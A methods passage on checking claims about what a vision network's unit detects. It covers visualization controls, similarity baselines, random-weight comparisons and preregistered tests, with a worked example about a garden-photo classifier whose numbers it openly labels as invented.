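When a paper compares a visualization with dataset examples, it should use the unit's response without penalties or a diversity term, because photographs don't receive those adjustments. It should also report how many photographs the researchers searched. The strongest of 50 million photographs will usually activate a unit more than the strongest of 50,000, so a visualization's response can look extreme only because the collection was small.

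Random weights can change the scale of a unit's response as well as what it detects. If the random unit's responses are a hundredth as large, a penalty with the same λ is a hundred times stronger relative to the response and may leave the image blank. The blank image would then reflect the choice of λ more than the effect of training. To avoid this, the researcher can rescale the penalty to match typical responses, or shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their overall distribution.

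Every measure of similarity between visualizations has its own weakness. Pixel distance is large between two images that show the same face in different positions. Comparing the activations that images produce in the visualized network avoids this problem, but two images can activate the same units without looking alike to a person. A separate image model may match human judgments of similarity, but it may also score images as similar because they share a style.

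Two baselines help interpret the average similarity between pictures of the same unit. The first is the similarity between pictures of different units made with the same settings. If pictures of the same unit average 0.80 and pictures of different units average 0.78, the settings explain nearly all of the resemblance. The second is the similarity between runs with identical seeds. Papers should also report the lowest similarities, because the average can hide a second facet of the unit. If nine of ten pictures match and one doesn't, 36 of the 45 pairs still match.

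For the prediction, the researchers write down the description, the test images, the measurement and the result that would count as failure before they record any responses. The test images must include cases where the description and its rivals predict different responses. Ordinary photographs can fail to do this. *Probing the Probes* trained directions for 148 concepts using, in place of real examples, images that a first classifier had wrongly accepted. These directions still sorted ordinary test photographs correctly 74% of the time, compared with 81% for directions trained on real examples. High accuracy on such photographs is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept.

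How the images are chosen matters more than how many there are. A useless description, for which each test is a fair coin toss, would get at least 15 of 20 tests right only about 2% of the time.

### An invented unit, from first picture to final claim

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher visualizes unit 88 of a network that classifies garden photographs. A single run of 512 steps, starting from noise, produces a yellow disc with a dark centre on a blue background. The researcher drafts the claim that unit 88 detects sunflowers against the sky.

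| Check | Result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Score the finished picture | 14.2, against 11.0 for the strongest of 50,000 photographs | The picture excites the unit, but lies outside the natural range |
| Continue to 2,560 steps | The response levels off at 15.1 and only the contrast changes | The pattern is not an intermediate result |
| Use ten seeds | Nine yellow discs, and one set of yellow and black stripes that scores 13.0 | "Sunflowers" becomes "yellow next to something dark" |
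| Compare the pictures in a separate image model | The discs average 0.74 with one another and 0.55 with the stripes, and pictures of different units average 0.53 | The stripes count as a separate facet |
| Start from average photographs of lawns and brick walls | The background stays green or red, and repainting it grey changes the response by 0.1 | "Against the sky" goes |
| Use a diffusion model as a second prior | Petals appear on some pictures and wings on others, always with yellow next to something dark | Petals are not part of the claim |
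| Use random weights, with the penalty rescaled | A grey texture | The yellow depends on training |

The claim is now that unit 88 responds to yellow next to something dark. To find out whether the unit responds to anything else, the researcher divides the 50,000 photographs into four bands by how strongly the unit responds to them and draws 50 at random from each band. Raters who don't know the unit's responses mark which photographs contain the pattern.

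| Response | Photographs | Share with the pattern | Estimated number with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 45,000 | 4% | 1,800 |
| 2 to 5 | 4,000 | 20% | 800 |
| 5 to 8 | 900 | 66% | 594 |
| Above 8 | 100 | 94% | 94 |

Only about 688 (69%) of the 1,000 photographs with a response above 5 contain the pattern, although the top band alone would suggest that the unit responds to almost nothing else. The pattern also isn't enough to excite the unit, since only 21% of the estimated 3,288 photographs that contain it have a response above 5. The 21% figure is rough because it depends heavily on two photographs out of 50 in the lowest band. Allowing for chance in that band gives a range of about 9% to 40%.

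The researcher next makes two predictions in advance about 40 new photographs that contain the pattern and activate the unit above 5. Turning the yellow areas blue should at least halve the unit's response to 30 or more of the photographs, and so should turning the dark areas white. As a control, the researcher recolours an equally large area elsewhere in each photograph.

Removing the yellow cuts the response in half in 34 photographs, compared with 3 for the control. Removing the dark areas does so in only 12, so the second prediction fails. Every visualization showed something dark beside the yellow, perhaps because it adds a little to the response, but in most of these photographs more than half of the response remains without it.

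Finally, the researcher fixes the unit's output at its average value and has the network classify 500 new photographs of bees and 500 of sunflowers. Correct classifications drop from 410 to 362 for bees and from 455 to 451 for sunflowers.

The paper can now report that yellow areas contribute strongly to unit 88's response in photographs like these, and that the classifier relies on the unit more for bees than for sunflowers. It should also report that 31% of the photographs with a response above 5 don't have yellow next to anything dark. Some of them may contain yellow alone, which the raters weren't asked to mark.
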